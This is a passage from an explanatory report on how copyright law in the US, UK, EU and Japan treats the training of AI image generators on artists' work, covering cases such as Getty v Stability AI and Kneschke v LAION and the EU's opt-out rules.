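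These results would make it hard for a developer to dismiss dilution as speculation, at least for stock images, but they wouldn't be enough to prove the illustrator's case. Mass Law Blog reads Chhabria as requiring proof that the particular defendant's model can produce works of the same kind, that these reach the market in large numbers, and that customers choose them over the originals. The marketplace study covers the output of many generators at once. The illustrator could supply some of the missing proof with records of her lost commissions and testimony from the publisher about which generator it uses now.

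Courts may also be too quick to assume that harm in one market will last. Lawfare published a reply to Chhabria arguing that new media have often enlarged the market for existing works and even made them more valuable. The stock image marketplace did grow, but so far the growth has not gone to people who make pictures without AI.

### How the arguments change for pictures

Artists have a better argument about purpose than authors do. The Justice Department called language models transformative partly because they can edit an email, translate a passage or write a skit, which no single novel can do. An image generator mostly makes pictures, and its customers include some of the same publishers and advertisers who used to hire illustrators. After *Warhol* and *Ross*, an artist's lawyer can argue that the original pictures and the generator's output serve the same purpose, regardless of how training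 processes them.

The illustrator's lawyer can also argue that the developer may have copied the portfolio because it was convenient rather than necessary, since researchers trained CommonCanvas on openly licensed pictures. The developer could answer that a model trained only on such pictures would be worse, and expert witnesses would have to test that claim. Copyright Alliance (2026) argued in the OpenAI case that robust markets for training licences already exist. Sag replies that licensing works for particular valuable collections but can't be extended to billions of works. Both could be right about pictures, because a developer can make a deal with a stock agency far more easily than with every illustrator who has a website.

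Developers can argue that the generator takes only what copyright doesn't protect from the 60 pictures, such as how fur looks in watercolour or what tends to go with the word "teacup". Experiments have recovered very few training pictures from large models. Unlike Ross, which copied headnotes for their particular legal points, the developer had no special interest in this fox. Courts in California would also have to consider the Ninth Circuit's search engine cases. The Copyright Alliance says those cases are different, and one obvious difference is that a search engine leads people to the original picture, while a generator gives them something to use instead.

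The developer's best argument may be that using the illustrator's 60 pictures did not cause her loss. If it had left them out of the training data, the generator would work just as well and the publisher would still have stopped hiring her. Her loss comes from the existence of generators, so she would suffer it even if the developer had licensed every picture it used. But the developer could make the same argument against each artist, even though it could not have built the model if it had left out all of their work. A class action would partly solve this problem, because the court would consider many artists' works together.

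Under current rulings, a developer has a reasonable chance of winning if its general-purpose generator rarely reproduces training pictures and the artist has no evidence of market harm. The fair use defence looks much weaker for a model fine-tuned on one illustrator's portfolio to sell covers in her style. That model would compete directly with her and could not serve its purpose without her pictures, so the facts would be closer to those in *Ross*.

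### The next rulings

The next big decision will probably be about text again. In September 2026, both sides in the New York litigation against OpenAI asked Judge Sidney Stein to rule on fair use without a trial. He has accepted 56 briefs from outsiders, according to *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026). Midjourney and Runway filed in support of OpenAI and Microsoft.

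A California judge is considering similar arguments in music publishers' lawsuit against Anthropic over song lyrics. On 21 October she seemed open to treating "mash-up" lyrics written by Claude as fair use, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. Nine days later she called the company's fair use arguments "slippery" and said she couldn't get clear answers about which outputs were at issue, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. The judge in *Andersen* could take up fair use at the hearing in September 2027.

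## Why did Britain drop its plan to let developers train unless artists object?

In December 2024, while American judges were working out whether training is fair use, the British government proposed changing the law to let developers train on any work they could lawfully access unless the rightholder had objected. Artists, musicians, publishers and newspapers fought the plan, and in March 2026 ministers withdrew their support for it without choosing an alternative. Existing law still applies, and the Court of Appeal is considering what it means for models trained abroad.

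### What British law already allowed

Britain's 2014 copyright exception for data mining covers only non-commercial research by people with lawful access to the work, who must credit the source where practical. For example, a doctoral student could use it to study how watercolourists paint fur.

It is hard to separate research from commerce when a university project becomes a product, as happened with Stable Diffusion. According to the UK government, the journal publisher RELX wanted guidance on this point and thought that anyone who trains a model under the research exception should need licences before selling it.

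Some developers also cite an exception for temporary copies, which exists for copies such as the web pages a browser stores. Such copies must be transient or incidental and have no economic significance of their own. A company would find it hard to argue that a dataset it keeps on disk and trains on repeatedly meets these conditions.

Large developers told the government they train their main models outside the UK, usually in the United States. British copyright law therefore matters most to start-ups and researchers who fine-tune those models in Britain and can't easily move the work elsewhere.

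### The four options

The government wanted rightholders to be able to control and charge for the use of their work, but it also wanted developers to have easy, lawful access to large amounts of online content. It set out four options and preferred option 3, which resembled the European Union's exception. The table shows how people responded. The online figures come from *Copyright and artificial intelligence statement of progress* (2025), and the others come from the government's final report, which also counted preferences sent by email.

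| Option | Main change | Online responses | All responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Leave the law alone | None | 7% | 10% |
| 1. Require licences in all cases | Stronger enforcement and disclosure, with little change to copyright itself | 88% | 81% |
| 2. Broad exception | Developers could copy any work they had lawful access to | 0.5% | Very few |
| 3. Exception with an opt-out | As in option 2, unless the rightholder had objected; developers would disclose more about training data | 3% | 3% |

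### What the responses measure

The consultation closed on 25 February 2025 with 11,520 responses, 10,110 of them through an online form. The government promised that people rather than AI would read them, and gave the job to about 80 officials.

Anyone could respond to the consultation, so the percentages don't measure public opinion as a poll would. Most responses reflected the views of rightholders and the creative industries. More than 3,000 used templates that campaigners had circulated, and officials counted each of these responses separately. Squire Patton Boggs' *A year on from UK government consultation on copyright and artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a "well-coordinated campaign" by high-profile rightholders.

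Even if every template response had backed option 1, more than 70% of the other responses would have backed it too. Those other responses aren't a representative sample either, because the same campaign probably prompted many people to write their own replies. The figures are good evidence of large and organised opposition, but they can't show what share of British artists opposed the plan, and the headline percentages don't separate illustrators from singers or publishers.

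Supporters of options 0 and 1 also disagreed less than the table suggests, because many who chose option 1 wanted to keep copyright as it was and add disclosure rules so that they could enforce it. The people who emailed seem to have been about equally split between these options, judging by the difference between the two columns.

Most creative respondents strongly opposed option 3, while most technology respondents favoured it or option 2. More than 90% of online respondents said developers should disclose the sources of their training material. Technology companies generally wanted disclosure to be voluntary and not very detailed, whereas many rightholders wanted enough detail to identify individual works.

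### Why the opt-out had so few supporters

Some creators objected to an opt-out in principle. UK Music, which represents the music industry, told the government that consent "must be obtained, never assumed". Others thought it would not work. The Creators' Rights Alliance, an umbrella group for writers, illustrators, photographers and others, called opting out "significantly burdensome" for individuals and "impossible" for large numbers of works.

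Several developers of large models opposed option 3 for the opposite reason. They expected opting out to become easy, which would leave the exception with little practical effect. Anthropic supported option 2, which it said would provide legal certainty. Google accepted a modified option 3, alongside a separate exception for research.

The government couldn't predict how many artists would object. If artists found it hard to object, the plan (option 3) would work much like option 2, which would have let developers train without permission and given artists no way to opt out. If most artists did object, developers would still need a great many licences and would have little reason to move their training to Britain.

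The two sides also disagreed about how an objection should work. Rightholders wanted one objection to cover every copy of a picture, while developers preferred to follow instructions posted where they collected the data. OpenAI feared that it would otherwise have to check for new objections before every training run. If a fan had reposted the Bristol illustrator's fox, her objection would have covered that copy under the rightholders' version, but probably not under the developers'. In a response from University College London, the legal scholar Alina Trapova pointed out that lawmakers would also have to decide whether an objection counts if the developer has already copied the work.

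### The fight in Parliament

Opponents of the plan used a bill on the use of data, which was already going through Parliament, to act before the government had decided. Beeban Kidron, a film director and independent member of the House of Lords, led attempts to make developers disclose the copyright works they used. She argued that rightholders couldn't enforce the law without knowing who had copied what. On 12 May 2025 the Lords voted for one version of this duty by 272 to 125. The government said the bill was the wrong place for it, and the House of Commons, where the government had a large majority, removed it. The Lords added new versions several times.

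This "ping pong" ended in a compromise, with the government agreeing to publish an economic assessment of all four options and a report on the use of copyright works in AI development by 18 March 2026 (Slaughter and May, *UK government opts out of its previously preferred proposal*, 2026). The bill became the Data (Use and Access) Act on 19 June 2025 (Wilkins, *Report on copyright and artificial intelligence presented to UK Parliament*, 2026).

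The Act does not require developers to disclose their training data, so Kidron's side lost on its main demand. But it set ministers a deadline and required them to make proposals on disclosure, licensing and enforcement, and to consider how these would affect individual copyright owners.

### Visual artists and the wider campaign

Musicians, authors and newspapers attracted most of the publicity. Ed Newton-Rex, a composer who had resigned from Stability AI over its position on fair use, organised a silent protest album (IPWatchdog, *Respondents to UK AI Consultation Overwhelmingly Want AI Companies to License Copyrighted*, 2025). Many newspapers carried the same protest on their front pages on the last day of the consultation. In an interview with ALCS, a collecting society for writers, Commons culture committee chair Caroline Dinenage named Elton John, Paul McCartney and high-profile authors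 as well-known critics of the government (*Dame Caroline Dinenage MP*, 2026).

The News Media Association wanted disclosures to include file names. The Publishers' Association cited a report that AI developers spend only 0.1% of their budgets on licensing.

Visual artists took part largely through joint bodies such as the Creators' Rights Alliance. The alliance told the government that large AI companies were hard to engage with, even for representative bodies, and that few licensing deals had benefited individual creators.

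Picture agencies were in a stronger position. Getty Images told the government that it negotiates licences for AI use and allocates a share of the fees to all the content it licenses. In June 2026, while its case against Stability was still going on, Getty announced a display agreement with OpenAI. Gould (2026) writes in *Why is the world's largest image library partnering with OpenAI?* that the agreement raises questions about the fair treatment of artists.

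Illustrators and photographers helped to show why an opt-out would be impractical for people who work alone, and the government gave this as one reason for dropping its plan. They probably could not have forced that decision by themselves. Their separate influence is impossible to measure because they were asking for much the same thing as more famous and better-funded groups.

### The retreat of March 2026

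On 18 March 2026 the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, announced that the government "no longer has a preferred option", as Computer Weekly's *UK government puts brakes on opt-out copyright exemption for AI* (2026) reported. In her statement, UK Parliament's *Copyright and AI Progress* (2026), Kendall acknowledged that the vast majority of the creative industries had rejected the opt-out.

The government dropped the plan partly because of the opposition, but also because it had little evidence that changing copyright would bring much AI investment to Britain. Developers could keep training in the United States, and courts there and in the EU had not yet settled how far their own rules went. The government's impact assessment gave only "an illustration" of the likely costs and benefits.

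Ministers withdrew their preference for the plan but did not rule out every future exception. They plan to gather more evidence and consider narrower exceptions, such as those for scientific research or detecting harmful content online. Such an exception could exclude models that generate work competing with the originals, which would rule out commercial image generators. The government also decided for now not to extend copyright law to models trained abroad, because it feared companies might withdraw products from Britain.

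### What the government has done since

Kendall promised four pieces of work:

- a consultation in the summer on digital replicas, meaning AI imitations of a person's face or voice
- a taskforce on labelling AI-generated content, with an interim report in the autumn
- a review of the tools that creators can use to control their work online, including disclosure of training data
- a working group on whether independent creators need help to license their work

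Kendall also said a pilot had begun for the Creative Content Exchange, a planned marketplace for digitised cultural material, with public institutions as its first users.

Progress has been slow. In the petition *Protect creators' rights*, Phelan asked for a law requiring developers to disclose the works they train on, and more than 10,000 people signed. On 27 August 2026 the government replied that it was still considering what role disclosure could play and whether to legislate.

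On 13 October the chair of the culture committee, Caroline Dinenage, wrote to the creative industries minister, Ian Murray. In the letter, the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026), she asked when the consultation on digital replicas would start, since the summer had passed. She also asked whether the labelling taskforce had made any progress and when the review of creators' tools would come out.

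In the letter, Dinenage first asked which minister was now in charge. The confusion is understandable, because Murray worked at the culture department, the reply to the petition came from the business department, and Narayan (2026), the minister for AI, was writing from the Cabinet Office. Dinenage asked for answers by 30 October, but none seem to have been published by early December.

### Getty Images v. Stability AI

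Getty's case in London could still change how British law treats foreign models, even though Getty dropped its claim over training for lack of evidence that the training happened in the UK. Getty also dropped its copyright claim over outputs, according to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd*. Stability had by then blocked the prompts that produced Getty's examples. The judge, Joanna Smith, required the final order to record that the court had not ruled on training, according to Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings*. Developers therefore can't cite the case as a ruling that unlicensed training is lawful in Britain.

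Getty's remaining claim was for secondary infringement, which covers dealing in infringing copies rather than making them. Slaughter and May's *High Court grants Getty permission to appeal copyright aspects* explains that a company can be liable for importing an "article" that it knows, or has reason to believe, is an "infringing copy". The rule also covers articles made abroad if making them in the UK would have infringed copyright. It applies easily to pirated books, and Getty argued that it also covered Stable Diffusion because training the model in Britain would have meant copying Getty's photographs without permission.

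Smith first had to decide whether a file of model weights can be an article. In November 2025 she held that it can, because an article can be intangible (Wilkins, 2025, *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others*). If articles had to be tangible, a trader might be liable for importing pirated films on discs but not for dealing in the same films as files.

Smith then held that these particular weights were not an infringing copy. An infringing copy must itself be a copy, and on her findings the weights had never contained Getty's pictures. It wasn't enough that somebody had copied photographs while making the model. Suppose a painter illegally photocopies a hundred photographs, studies them, throws them away and then paints a new landscape. The photocopies infringe, but that doesn't make the landscape an infringing copy.

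That conclusion depended heavily on how Getty argued its case. The law firm Burges Salmon points out that Getty did not claim the model stored copies of its works. Smith therefore did not have to assess experiments like the one that recovered the portrait of Ann Graham Lotz. In its report, the government accepts that a claimant with evidence of stored copies might get a different result.

Getty won a small part of its trade mark claim because some generated pictures carried versions of its watermarks. According to the law firm CMS, the finding covers only old versions of Stable Diffusion (1.x and 2.x). Smith rejected Stability's argument that only users were responsible for the watermarks. But the ruling protects Getty's brand rather than its photographs, so it's of little use to an artist without a trade mark.

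### The appeal

In December 2025 Smith let Getty appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", a point she said has "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models" (Tobitt, 2025, *Getty vs Stability AI ruling is 'damp squib'*). She refused Stability permission to appeal on trade marks. The Court of Appeal heard Getty's case in the week of 9 November 2026. Pinsent Masons published *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* the same week. No judgment had appeared by early December.

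*Permission to appeal granted in Getty Images v Stability copyright claim* sets out Getty's argument, which depends on how Stability made the model. The statutory test is whether making the article in the UK would have infringed copyright, and Getty says meeting that test is enough, whatever the finished article contains. The opposite reading lets a developer copy pictures abroad and bring the resulting product to Britain without permission, which is a point in Getty's favour.

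The argument against Getty is that its reading ignores the word "copy" in "infringing copy". The reading could also cover much more than image generators, such as an app that identifies mushrooms. The app may have learned from unlicensed photographs, but it never produces a picture that could compete with them.

If Getty wins, importing a model could infringe copyright even if nobody can extract a training picture from it. An illustrator would need to show that the developer trained on her work, and that the importer knew or had reason to believe that the model was an infringing copy. British start-ups that build on foreign models could also be liable for possessing or dealing in them. Some developers might buy licences, and others might withhold their models from Britain, as the government fears. A service that runs its model on a server abroad might avoid the rule, since nobody would be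 importing the model.

A win for Getty would also make the government's decision to drop option 3 more useful to artists. If Parliament had passed it, developers could lawfully have trained in Britain on pictures whose owners hadn't opted out. A model trained abroad on those pictures would then probably not count as an infringing copy, even on Getty's reading of the law.

If Stability wins on Smith's reasoning, a developer can train a model abroad and release it in Britain without British licences, as long as the weights contain no copies. The permission rule that artists defended in the consultation would still apply to training in the UK, but it would not cover most large models. An artist could object to a foreign model under British law only by showing that it contains or reproduces their work.

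## Does the European Union's opt-out protect artists?

The plan that British ministers dropped resembled a rule the European Union already has. An artist there can stop a commercial developer from training on her pictures, but only if she objects in a form that software can read before the developer copies them. Her objection works much better on her own website than on anyone else's. She can't object when a research organisation does the copying.

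### Two exceptions

The rules come from the EU's 2019 directive on copyright in the digital single market, which has two exceptions for text and data mining.

Article 3 lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions copy works for scientific research if they have lawful access to them, and rightholders cannot opt out. Article 4 lets anyone else, including a company selling an image generator, copy lawfully accessible works for mining unless the rightholder has reserved that use. For works on the web, the reservation should be machine-readable.

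The directive doesn't specify what form an objection must take. A photographer's lawsuit in Hamburg has become the main test case on this question for pictures.

### Kneschke v. LAION

In April 2023 the stock photographer Robert Kneschke found "heaps" of his pictures in a LAION dataset, according to PetaPixel's *Court Rules Against Photographer Who Sued AI Dataset for Copyright Theft* (2024). He asked LAION to remove them, and LAION replied that it had no copies, only a database of links.

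The lawsuit concerns the copy LAION made before it had a link to publish. In the second half of 2021, it downloaded a preview of one of Kneschke's photographs from a stock agency's website to check whether the picture matched its caption. The site prohibited access by "automated programs, applets, bots or the like". These facts come from a press release by Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which CEPIC, the picture agencies' association, reprinted in *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026).

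The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed the claim in September 2024 because it thought the German version of the research exception covered the download. In passing, it suggested that a ban written in ordinary language might be machine-readable, since modern software can interpret sentences. But it didn't have to decide that question, because nobody can opt out of the research exception.

The Higher Regional Court dismissed Kneschke's appeal in December 2025. It agreed that the download was a reproduction made without his consent, but held that both exceptions allowed it.

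On the general exception, the judges reasoned that comparing a picture with its caption is already analysis because it produces information about whether the two match, so they didn't need to decide whether training a generator also counts as mining. They rejected the agency's ban because Kneschke had not shown that software could read it in 2021. This is hard for a photographer to prove because it requires evidence of what crawlers could do several years earlier.

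For the research exception, the judges accepted LAION as a research organisation and the dataset as methodical work aimed at future knowledge. Commercial developers can use the dataset too, but the judges thought this followed naturally from publishing it openly. Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V. (Higher Regional Court Hamburg)* describes the research exception as "broad and unrestricted".

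The second ground matters more for artists, because LAION could have relied on the research exception even if the agency had blocked every crawler with correctly written code. That exception covers only LAION's own copies. A company that uses LAION's list to download the pictures again makes new copies, and if it is building a commercial product, it must rely on Article 4 to make them lawfully. It should then respect any valid objection in place when it downloads.

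Kneschke appealed again, and the Federal Court of Justice heard the case on 3 September 2026. The presiding judge, Thomas Koch, confirmed that the download was a reproduction, so the remaining dispute is whether an exception justified it. Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training* reports that Kneschke's lawyer said LAION's process wasn't data mining, because mining means evaluating large amounts of data and LAION had looked at one picture and one caption at a time. LAION's lawyer called the process a model example of mining. Kneschke's argument seems hard to defend because LAION made the same comparison billions of times, but it has some basis, since the comparison revealed nothing about patterns across pictures.

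According to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026), the court will announce its decision on 17 December. The decision may not end the case. Koch explained at the hearing that if the directive leaves a question open, his court must refer it to the Court of Justice of the European Union.

### Objections that software can read

The usual way to object is through robots.txt, a text file in which a website's owner tells crawlers which pages to avoid. To refuse AI training, an owner has had to list each company's crawler by name, such as OpenAI's GPTBot, and add new ones as they appear.

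According to Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, Szpunar, the adviser to the Court of Justice, accepts robots.txt as a common means of objecting. He thinks even a sentence in a website's terms of use may be enough if current crawlers can reliably interpret it. The Hamburg appeal ruling is consistent with this because it concerned crawlers in 2021. The same sentence on the agency's website could therefore have been invalid in 2021 and valid now. A photographer would need to know when the developer copied her picture to know whether her objection counted, and usually only the developer knows that.

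Developers have begun to agree on a simpler way to opt out. On 30 October 2026, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI said they would recognise a single robots.txt entry that refuses training by all of them. The entry names a purpose, AI training, instead of a crawler, as is normal in the file. The same day, an Anthropic employee submitted the technical draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards. *Google joins OpenAI and Anthropic in promising new scraping controls* (Moon, 2026) lists Anthropic among the companies that have pledged support.

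Artists could easily get the opt-out wrong, because the draft does not count a general instruction telling all crawlers to stay away as an objection to training (Cornelißen, 2026, *Gemeinsames robots.txt-Signal gegen KI-Training*). Someone who blocked every crawler years ago would still need to add the new entry, although a court might accept the old one as an objection, since the draft isn't law. In *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*, Sasson (2026) noted on 1 November that none of the three companies honoured the signal yet. Abu-Fadel (2026) stresses in *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* that websites depend on companies keeping their word. Stability and Midjourney are not among the four firms backing the signal.

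Robots.txt also has a basic weakness for pictures because it belongs to a website. If somebody saves a picture and posts it elsewhere, the objection doesn't go with it. The Creator Assertions Working Group, a technical group, has proposed writing the objection into the image file instead. De Champris (2026), in *Copyright & AI*, argues that this can't work at scale because people can alter such data, websites routinely strip it out, and it doesn't reliably show who owns the picture. The article comes from a project of CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, which has an interest in keeping the number of signals small. Stripping is still a serious problem for artists, because a stripped file looks just like one whose maker never objected.

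The European Commission tried to settle this by drawing up a list of generally agreed opt-out methods. It asked for views in early 2026 and considered seven options. Participants disagreed at a workshop in June, and the Commission postponed the next one. De Champris complains that the Commission left technology trade associations out of the workshops.

### One photograph on three websites

Suppose a photographer in Porto shows her picture of a lighthouse in fog on her own website and sells it through a stock agency, and a fan posts it on a page about lighthouses. In December 2026, a company downloads pictures from all three sites to train a commercial image generator.

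| Where the copy is | What the company finds there | Does an objection cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Her own website | A robots.txt entry refusing AI training | Yes, if she posted it before the download |
| The agency's website | A sentence in the terms of use banning bots | Perhaps, if current crawlers can reliably understand it |
| The fan's page | Nothing | Unsettled in law, and unlikely to work in practice |

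A photographer's objection may fail even on her own website. If she has named only the crawlers of OpenAI and Google, another company can argue that she never objected to its crawler. If a company stored her photograph in 2022, it doesn't need to visit her website again and may never see the objection.

An artist whose pictures are on an agency's website depends on the agency to opt out. The agency may write its ban on training badly, or it may not want one because it would rather license her pictures for training. If her contract allows that, the agency can sell the licence even if she objects.

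The fan's page is the hardest case. Article 4 lets rightholders reserve the use of a work, so the photographer could argue that her reservation covers every copy of the photograph. The company would answer that its crawler can't detect a reservation in a file on a different website. She might also argue that a copy posted without permission isn't lawfully accessible. According to Cornelißen, Szpunar applies that condition to obviously illegal sources such as pirate sites. A fan's page about lighthouses doesn't look like one. Her surest remedy is to get the fan to take the picture down.

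An AI company needs only one usable copy of a picture. If it respects an artist's robots.txt file and skips her agency's site, it can still train on her picture of a lighthouse from a fan's page. The opt-out is therefore weakest for pictures that many people have shared, which are also the ones a model is most likely to memorise.

### Song lyrics in Munich

A model that memorises a work may fall outside the exception. GEMA, the society that collects royalties for German songwriters and music publishers, sued OpenAI over song lyrics that ChatGPT reproduced. In November 2025 the Munich I Regional Court ruled that OpenAI's models contained copies of the lyrics.

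The court compared the lyrics in the training data with the chatbot's output. It found the texts too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence, according to PwC's *LG München*. Under the headnotes in Bavaria's legal database, Gesetze Bayern (2025), a model can contain a reproduction in the legal sense if its weights physically fix the work and someone can make it perceptible indirectly. The song does not have to be stored as a separate file in the model.

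OpenAI relied on the mining exception. The Munich court accepted that the exception covers copies a developer makes while assembling training data, but not the memorised lyrics. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* explains that this is because a copy that stays in the finished model no longer serves the purpose of mining. The court distinguished the Hamburg case on this ground, since LAION had used the photograph only to check a caption.

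The judgment also makes the company responsible for what the chatbot produces in response to simple prompts. Responsibility may shift to a user who provokes the output, but asking for a song's lyrics isn't provocation (LG München I, 2025).

This reasoning applies to pictures as well as text, and so do the German provisions on reproduction and mining. The portrait of Ann Graham Lotz would be a strong case, because Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced it when prompted with only her name, which could hardly be a coincidence. A German court following the Munich ruling would probably find that the model contains a copy of the portrait.

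The evidence would be harder to get for most pictures than for lyrics. A court can compare lyrics word by word, but it has to judge how similar two pictures are, and two photographs of a white mug on a table may look alike by chance. The ruling also doesn't help the many artists whose pictures no one can extract. But it gives the others an advantage over the opt-out, because if the exception doesn't cover memorised works, an artist can sue over one even if she never objected to training or the developer took it from a fan's page.

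The Munich ruling comes from a court of first instance, and an appeal is before the city's Higher Regional Court. Freshfields' *AI training copyright part 2 text and data mining under court scrutiny* mentions criticism that the judges took a "short-cut" to find OpenAI liable.

### Like Company v. Google

The first case on generative AI to reach the Court of Justice is also about text. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, runs a news site about Lake Balaton. In July 2023 the site reported that the singer Kozsó wanted to introduce freshwater dolphins to an aquarium there. Someone later asked Google's chatbot Gemini to summarise the article, and the reply described a pool 25 metres long and 15 metres wide, which the article did not mention (Rijo, 2026, *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*).

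Like Company relies on a special right for press publishers rather than copyright, so an illustrator couldn't bring the same claim. What Szpunar wrote about training in November 2026 matters more to artists. He advised the judges not to answer the questions about training, but gave his own view and said that some of his views on these hypothetical matters were provisional.

He thinks Article 4 generally allows developers to train language models on protected works. They must have lawful access, which rules out bypassing technical barriers, and they must respect opt-outs.

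Szpunar also considered the three-step test, a general limit on copyright exceptions in EU law. Under the test, an exception may apply only in certain special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work, and must not unreasonably harm the rightholder's legitimate interests. Artists might hope to use it to argue that generated pictures take their commissions, much as American plaintiffs argue market dilution. Szpunar concluded that the test does not require a narrower reading of the exception. If the judges agree, European artists will find it hard to defeat the exception by proving only that generated pictures compete with their work.

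His position doesn't necessarily conflict with the Munich ruling. He says training is allowed as a rule, which leaves room for a different answer when a model memorises a work. But a court that adopted his approach would assume training is lawful unless an artist showed why her case is different.

Szpunar was more sympathetic to rightholders on outputs. A chatbot that fetches an article to write an answer is allowed to repeat the facts. But according to the Court of Justice of the European Union, Szpunar thinks it may infringe the publisher's right if it got the article unlawfully, for example by getting around a paywall, or if the answer reuses the article's expression so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original. He rejected Google's argument that publishers who make articles free to read have silently agreed to this use. However, Rijo reports that Szpunar thinks the dolphin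 summary probably doesn't infringe.

The provider of the chatbot is responsible if such uses are inherent in its business model, or if it hasn't taken credible and effective measures against them. A similar rule for image generators would help artists and studios. Stability's services refused hardly any prompts in the test by Hoag and colleagues, so under such a rule the company might struggle to show that its measures were effective. The opinion doesn't extend the rule to image generators, because it deals only with press articles.

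The case is a poor basis for settling the law on training. The European Copyright Society, a group of legal scholars, urged the court to be cautious because the facts were unclear. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, counts 34 assumptions about the market in the opinion, 18 of them without a source, and objects most to the assumption that publishers can bargain with Google. An illustrator has even less bargaining power, since a developer would hardly notice the loss of 60 pictures. The judges have begun their deliberations but have not set a date for the ruling.

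### What the AI Act adds

Under copyright law alone, an artist has to discover that a developer ignored her opt-out and then sue. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires anyone who offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU to have a policy for identifying and respecting opt-outs, and to publish a summary of the content used for training. The Commission's guidelines treat large text-to-image models as general-purpose models.

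These duties apply to models on the European market even if the developer trained them elsewhere. A developer in California that ignored a Portuguese photographer's robots.txt file could therefore be in breach of the AI Act, even if no European court could hear a copyright claim about the copying.

A voluntary code of practice describes how developers can meet the duty on opt-outs. Companies that sign it promise to follow robots.txt and other opt-out methods that standards bodies have adopted or that emerge from the Commission's discussions. They also promise to avoid piracy sites, take steps against infringing outputs and give rightholders a contact for complaints. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act but can choose another way to do so.

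The public summary gives artists less information than most of them have asked for. The Commission's template requires developers to name the main datasets and list the websites they took the most material from, but they don't have to list individual works. In the example from Porto, the stock agency would probably be listed, but the photographer's own website might not be. If the developer had used a public dataset such as LAION's, the photographer could at least search that.

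Cornelißen reports that Szpunar points to these summaries as a way for rightholders to check that developers respect their objections. An artist can learn from them that a company took pictures from a website, which may be reason enough to ask more questions. But a list of websites doesn't show whether the company skipped the pages it was supposed to skip.

The duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025. Fines would not go to artists, and the Act doesn't give them a right to payment when their work is used for training.

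### Pressure to change the rule

Many European artists want to reverse the opt-out so that developers have to ask permission first. The European Guild for AI Regulation, a campaign that artists started in 2023, demands explicit consent before anyone trains on a work, which most artists in the German survey also wanted. A broad coalition of European rightholders' organisations complained that the code of practice and the template for summaries, both released in the summer of 2025, failed to protect creators.

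In a 2025 draft report, Axel Voss, a German conservative member of the European Parliament, proposed detailed disclosure of the works used in training, a central register of opt-outs at the EU's intellectual property office, and payment to rightholders. If a developer failed to disclose its training data, the law would presume that it had used the claimant's work. This presumption might help an illustrator who can't check what a dataset contains more than a better way to opt out would. But such a report can't change the law, because only the Commission can propose EU legislation.

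Collecting societies could make the existing opt-out easier by objecting for all their members at once. In a case about music, LG München I (2026) describes a contract that gives the claimant, a collecting society, the exclusive right to use its members' works in AI systems, including for training. The court also notes that the society declared a mining reservation in the legal notice on its website. A society for visual artists could do the same, but a crawler that finds a picture on a fan's page would still have no reason to check the society's website.

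Developers generally want to keep the opt-out and agree on common technical standards. De Champris wants the Commission to leave the technical choices to bodies such as the IETF, where developers take part. *The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026) defends the opt-out on economic grounds. The Lisbon Council, a Brussels think tank, published the study, and Meta paid for it.

Biga estimates that by 2035 a completely free exception could add €1.2 trillion to the EU's economic output, compared with a rule that required permission. The opt-out would keep €942 billion of that gain, or 79%, and the other €258 billion would be lost because rightholders can refuse. The estimate rests on the argument that if every picture's owner has to agree, the cost of finding and asking them will stop projects that would benefit most people.

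That cost is real for a dataset of billions of pictures. The figures are much less certain, because they assume that a permission rule would substantially slow AI development in Europe. The British government looked for similar evidence and found little. Developers can already train in the United States and sell the result in Europe, so it's unclear how much of the gain depends on European copyright law. An illustrator also can't tell from the totals what would happen to her own income.

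Biga adds that creators keep their rights over outputs even where training is free. This helps the owner of a famous character a good deal, but does little for an illustrator whose pictures a generator imitates without copying.

Both sides have reason to want clearer rules on opting out. Biga wants standard, machine-readable opt-outs, which would help a photographer trying to write one. Replacing the opt-out with a rule requiring permission would take much longer, because the Parliament and the member states' governments would have to agree on a new directive and each country would then have to adopt it.

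## How do Japan and China treat artists' complaints?

Japanese law doesn't give artists even the limited opt-out that Europe does. A developer can copy an illustrator's pictures to train a commercial model even if she has objected in machine-readable form. China has no clear rule on training, because its highest court considered the question in 2026 and left it open. In both countries, an artist has a better chance if she complains about a picture a generator has produced than about its training. The main exception is fine-tuning, because under Japanese guidance and a Chinese court ruling, training a model to reproduce one artist's work or one character can infringe copyright.

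### Japan's exception for training

In 2009 Japan became the first country to adopt a copyright exception for data analysis, according to Ueno's *'General Understanding' on AI and Copyright in Japan*. The current version, Article 30-4 of the Copyright Act, took effect in January 2019, more than three years before Stable Diffusion came out.

Japan's Article 30-4 lets people use a work as far as necessary if their purpose is neither to enjoy the thoughts or sentiments expressed in it nor to let others enjoy them. AIPPI's *Generative AI Development & Copyright Protection* explains that enjoyment means satisfying a viewer's intellectual or emotional wants, for example by looking at the work. Somebody who hangs a print of a heron on the wall enjoys the picture in this sense, but a program that measures how often grey occurs next to blue in a million pictures does not. Article 30-4 lists data analysis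 as an example of a permitted use.

A slide from Japan's Cabinet Office (内閣府) describes a harder case, in which a studio extracts information from landscape photographs to make a computer-generated film. If the studio wants the audience to recognise the essential features of the photographs, it also has a purpose of enjoyment, and Article 30-4 doesn't cover the copying.

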